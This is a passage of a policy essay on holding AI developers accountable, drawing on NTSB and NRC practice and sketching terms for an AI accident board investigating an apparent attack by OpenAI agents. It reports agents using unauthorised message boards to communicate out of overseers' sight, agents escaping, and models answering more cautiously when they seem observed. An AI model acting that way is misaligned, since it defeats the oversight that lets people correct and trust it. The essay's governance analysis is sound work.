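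Tetlock and Mellers also compare judging people by their results with judging them by their methods, and both can go wrong. The food company H. J. Heinz once paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose every year, so managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. If a regulator judged an AI developer by its number of incidents, the developer could similarly classify fewer events as incidents. But people judged only by their methods may produce impressive paperwork to keep critics away. A forum should therefore ask how a company reached its decision and then check the answer against what happened.

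Most of this research took place in laboratories, with little at stake. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountable staff sometimes emphasised what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. The same could easily happen in an AI safety team, because the team knows its chief executive's views very well.

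The research suggests that a forum should ask for reasons while a decision is still open. A model card comes too late for this, because the company has already decided to release the model and is writing partly to defend that choice. A developer could instead tell a regulator, before the final tests, which results would make it delay the release. Its staff would then have to consider that question while the answer might still change what they did.

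The forum's members should also avoid announcing the answer they want, because a developer will give known critics a legal defence and known admirers reassurance. Rob Bonta was entitled to call OpenAI's tests "unsafe experiments", but after saying so in public he can no longer be an audience whose views the company doesn't know. This is one reason to have different people investigate and prosecute.

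### How the United States investigates air accidents

American aviation has separated accident investigation from regulation for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents but does not regulate the industry. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, which matters because the board often has to criticise the department's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

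After a major crash, an NTSB employee called the investigator-in-charge leads the investigation. NTSB specialists lead groups on subjects such as the engines, the aircraft's structure and the crew. The board has only about 400 staff and cannot know every aircraft in detail, so it brings in the manufacturer, the airline and the unions as "parties". Boeing's engineers, for example, help examine the wreck of a Boeing aircraft.

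The parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them, or release information about the investigation without the board's permission. They can correct factual errors and propose conclusions, which the board publishes, but the board's staff write the analysis. The board's members then debate the draft at a public meeting and vote on the probable cause. The board also publishes much of the evidence, including interview transcripts and test results.

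In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon, and the National Transportation Safety Board made Boeing a party to its investigation. Two months later the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not supplied records of the work on that panel or the names of the employees who might have done it. Boeing then supplied names, but said it could find no record of the work. In June Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and its own view of what had happened. In response, the board cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's information. It also said it would subpoena the company to a hearing where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question witnesses.

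In 2025 the board concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight. METR and Redwood could not have reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI, because they had agreed not to examine its safeguards. The Boeing case also shows how a company can take part in an investigation without controlling it. The investigators used Boeing's knowledge but withdrew a privilege when it broke the rules.

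Other bodies, not the board, decide who should pay or go to prison and impose any other consequences. For example, the FAA grounded similar aircraft the day after the panel blew out, and later stopped Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX. Congress has barred the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though both sides can use the facts investigators collected.

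The board can only recommend changes. If it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Manufacturers have no such duty, so the rules for an AI version of the board should require developers to respond to its recommendations in the same way.

Victims' relatives cannot be parties, partly because they may sue, but the board briefs them before it releases findings. Relatives have sometimes achieved more through politics. After a crash near Buffalo in 2009, those of the victims campaigned for stricter rules on pilots' training and rest, and Congress passed a law the following year.

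The system has weaknesses. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, warned around 2000 that the lawsuits after a crash give the parties a strong interest in steering the investigation. The board's independence is also less secure than its formal protections suggest. In 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term had ended.

### Inspectors inside nuclear plants

The NTSB usually arrives after something has gone wrong, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Under its long-standing rules, the plant gives them an office and the same access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors read logs, attend meetings and watch tests, and the commission publishes their reports. The NRC also limits how many years an inspector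 can stay at one plant, so that they do not grow too attached to it.

The rule against warnings would need a technical equivalent for AI developers. Transluce found that models answer more cautiously when a user seems to work at an AI company, so an inspector's questions to a model should look like an ordinary user's.

Nuclear plants also need a licence, which puts the burden of persuasion on the operator. The operator must satisfy the commission that the plant is safe before running it, answer rounds of written questions, and get approval before changing the technical limits in the licence. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could not have amended its own policy to drop its promise to pause training without first convincing a regulator that the collective action problem justified the change.

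But licensing is slow. The commission took about three and a half years to review NuScale's design for a small reactor, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then. A regulator could instead license a company's security and testing facilities, which change less often than its models. Resident inspectors could check the tests on each new model without repeating the whole review.

Good access does not guarantee good decisions. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stationed inspectors at the plant for years. Its staff had wanted the plant to shut for checks by the end of 2001, but the commission let it run for about six more weeks. The commission's inspector general later concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner expense.

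### Rewriting the terms of the Hugging Face investigation

Suppose Congress had created an AI accident board with powers like the NTSB's before July 2026, and the board had investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would not have negotiated the terms below. They are an illustration, and no legislature has proposed them.

1. Scope: The board decides what to investigate, including the company's decisions, its safeguards and its public statements about the incident. The company may suggest questions but may not remove any.
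2. Access: The company preserves all relevant records and models from the moment it learns of the incident. Investigators search its systems themselves, and may run the models in isolation.
3. Interviews: Investigators choose whom to question, including executives and former staff. Witnesses may bring their own lawyer, but nobody who represents the company.
4. Reasoned replies: The company answers factual questions within five working days, and questions about its reasons within ten. An answer about a decision must state who made it, what evidence they had, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.
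5. Follow-up: If a reply is incomplete, the board explains what is missing and the company has three working days to supply it. The board may then question the responsible executive at a recorded hearing.
6. Redaction: The company has five working days to propose cuts to a draft report, with a reason for each. A reviewer with security clearance, whom a court appoints, decides within another five. Damage to the company's reputation is not a valid reason.
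7. Publication: The board publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days of starting work and a full report within six months. The company may publish a reply alongside it.
8. Referral: The board imposes no penalties. It refers suspected breaches of the law, false answers and refusals to answer to an authority that can act on them. That authority has 60 days to state publicly whether it will act, and why.

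The wider scope would have mattered most. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, but the investigators' terms of reference did not cover this. An accident board would have asked who at OpenAI knew about the message boards in May, what they did about them, and why agents could still leave messages for each other in July. The equivalent question in the signalling case is the one about the engineer's memo.

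Suppose OpenAI had replied that its staff knew about the message boards but thought they were harmless. Under the fourth term, it would also have had to state what evidence the staff had that they were harmless. If nobody had read the messages, the board could have asked why. If a researcher had proposed isolating the agents and a manager had refused because it would slow training, the board could have interviewed both. The manager may have had a good reason, and under these terms the public would probably learn what it was.

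Wijk and colleagues also did not see OpenAI's report on the attack before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. An accident board could have compared that report with the company's records.

Under the second term, the board would not have had to rely on OpenAI to select the data. The shared package store's full record had about 20 million entries. The investigators worked directly with the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual message prefix, and examined the rest only with an OpenAI researcher's help. The board would also have needed its own computing budget, and an AI model from another developer to read the transcripts, because one of OpenAI's attacking models had summarised them for the investigators.

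Running HPIM, the main model in the attack, would have been the riskiest step. The board would have needed sealed computers with no internet connection, perhaps at a government laboratory. If it could not run HPIM safely, it should have left the model encrypted and explained in its report what it could not test.

The 30-day deadline could also lead the board to publish errors. If the board had started on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, its preliminary report would have been due on 20 August, six days before METR and Redwood published theirs. Allowing ten working days for redaction, the board would have had to finish its draft by 6 August. The report might therefore have contained the mistake about the agent PHASEONE that the investigators corrected only in mid-August. I think getting facts out early justifies an occasional error, provided that the board corrects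 it prominently.

A company could offer most of the first seven terms by contract today, with a retired judge deciding on redactions. But the company could end the contract, and no contract could oblige an attorney general to respond to a referral.

### Secrets

Companies would probably object most to letting someone else decide on redactions. Some of their concern is reasonable, because a competitor could copy a training method from a public report, and a criminal could copy an attack.

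The law can avoid much of the problem by distinguishing between showing a secret to an investigator and publishing it. The board could read sensitive records on the company's premises and keep few copies, since its own archive would be an obvious target for hackers. The reviewer would then rule only on the passages the board wanted to publish. There is a precedent in aviation, where the NTSB can publish a trade secret to protect health and safety but normally has to let the owner object first. The illustration gives companies more protection because someone outside the board decides.

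Legislators should decide at the start what companies may withhold as trade secrets. Lawfare warns that trade-secret exemptions in proposed state laws would generally let companies remove information that is critical to safety. The exemptions could also weaken stricter laws later. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from taking property, including trade secrets, without compensation. If a state has promised to protect a secret and a later law requires its publication, the owner has a stronger claim that the state is taking something of value.

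### Can the government make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as forbid it, and companies increasingly use it to challenge disclosure laws. The main test case on AI is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). LawAI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI published their summaries.

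On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The company, now called SpaceXAI, asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to reverse that decision on 18 November. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The outcome depends largely on which legal test the court uses. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three. The most lenient applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most laws pass it. Under the intermediate test, the state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Laws rarely survive the strictest test. Bernal used the intermediate test and cautioned that xAI might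 still win in the end.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could also threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Campaigners who support AB 2013 thought this unlikely. But Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who opposes the suit, warned that repeated challenges could cause such laws to go in and out of force while AI advances.

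A ruling on climate disclosure gives some idea of which disclosures the court might let a state require. On 9 November, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It blocked the state from requiring reports on their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or on the financial risks they face from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court saw the risk reports as subjective predictions about a politically contested subject. The ruling is a preliminary judgment about which side was likely to win, and the case continues.

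By the same reasoning, California can probably make a developer report how many of its agents escaped and when. It may have more trouble making a developer publish its opinion of the risk of catastrophe, as SB 53 requires. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question.

The accident board's terms mostly follow that advice. The board asks what the company decided and why it did so at the time, which are facts about the past. It then publishes its own conclusions and does not make the company publish any. Courts also routinely allow subpoenas for documents and testimony in a particular investigation. But the board could not avoid the First Amendment just by keeping the answers confidential. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that required online businesses to write reports on the risks their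 products posed to children, even though the state would have kept those reports secret.

In the climate case, a lower court must now decide whether California can enforce the surviving emissions rules without the others. Legislators could avoid that problem by writing each part of an AI law to work on its own. The First Amendment does not restrict the EU's AI Office, so Europe might get explanations that American states cannot demand.

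### Speed, capture and candour

A full NTSB investigation often takes more than a year, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. But the NTSB publishes preliminary facts early and can issue urgent recommendations while it is still investigating. Similarly, an AI board that found a flaw in how developers isolate their agents could warn all of them in the first week of an investigation.

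A harder problem is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Rotating inspectors is not enough to prevent it. In the NRC's decision at Davis-Besse, the pressure to spare the owner affected more senior officials. Publishing the company's reasons and the board's response would help more, because outsiders could then see when the board had accepted a weak answer. Politicians can also capture a board, and fixed terms guard against this only if the president cannot dismiss members over an unwelcome report.

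The eighth term may also make companies less candid, because the board could refer what it learned to a prosecutor. A sensible limit would keep witnesses' statements and the board's conclusions out of lawsuits unless someone lied, as Congress has done for the NTSB's reports. A prosecutor could still obtain the company's logs and emails separately, and California would have to prove its case from those records. An engineer could then explain a mistake to the board without strengthening the state's case.

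Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. Pilots can trust NASA more easily because it can't punish them. AI engineers could report to a similarly neutral body, although a description of an unusual model might identify the company even if the report doesn't name it.

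### Too many forums

A developer may also face several forums that want different things. Jonathan Koppell, a scholar of public administration, called the result "multiple accountabilities disorder" in a 2005 study of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. He distinguished five meanings of accountability: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. An organisation that tries to meet all five may satisfy nobody, because obeying its overseer can mean ignoring its users. Bovens describes a similar problem of "many eyes", in which forums ask for different information and apply different standards.

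OpenAI already has this problem. Fifteen attorneys general asked it to stop the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face attack, but under its Code of Practice the EU expects developers to test whether their models could help with cyberattacks. A company that stopped all such tests would satisfy the attorneys general but fall short of the Code. It could also use the conflict as an excuse, telling each forum that another's demands kept it from complying.

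Sharing the fact-finding and keeping the judgements separate makes more sense than giving one forum all the power. A single forum would remove the conflict, but one mistake or one captured official could then end all scrutiny. The accident board would collect the records and interview the witnesses once. Other authorities could send it questions and use its evidence, and could still investigate for themselves if the board refused to ask those questions. If two authorities gave a company incompatible orders, they would have to agree on which took priority instead of leaving the company to choose.

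Outside bodies could rely on the same account of what a company did without agreeing about anything else. For example, a court might find that OpenAI broke no law, while a Senate committee might decide that the law was too weak.
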